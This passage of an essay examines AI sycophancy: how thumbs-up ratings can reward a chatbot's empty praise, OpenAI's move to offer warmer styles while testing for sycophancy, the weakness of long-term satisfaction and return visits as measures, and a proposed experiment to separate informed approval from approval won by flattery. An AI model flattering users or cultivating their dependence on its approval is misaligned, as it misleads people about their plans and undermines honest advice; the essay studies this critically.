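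The clicks most likely reflected both a value and an error. Many users probably wanted warmth, and many probably also took the praise more seriously than it deserved. OpenAI has since treated the two separately, by letting users choose a friendlier or warmer style while it tests for sycophancy. This resembles Coyne's advice to split the task and seems a sensible compromise. It won't always work, because someone who wants support for leaving her job may take honest doubt as a lack of warmth.

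OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction has a similar weakness. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Simo describes a balance between what people say they want in the moment and what they actually want from AI over time. But a flattered user can stay satisfied for years without learning that the praise was empty. OpenAI also treats regular return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, although people might return because they have come to depend on its approval. The company earns money from subscriptions, which is another reason it shouldn't be the only judge of what users really want.

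A more direct test would return to users who had given a flattering answer a thumbs-up. Half would see the model praise the opposite plan just as warmly, half would see an unrelated answer, and all would then rate the original answer again. If 40% of the first group and 90% of the second still approved, about half the users would have approved only because they took the praise seriously. To overrule the 40% who still liked the answer even after seeing the model praise the opposite plan, a developer would need a reason other than their ignorance.
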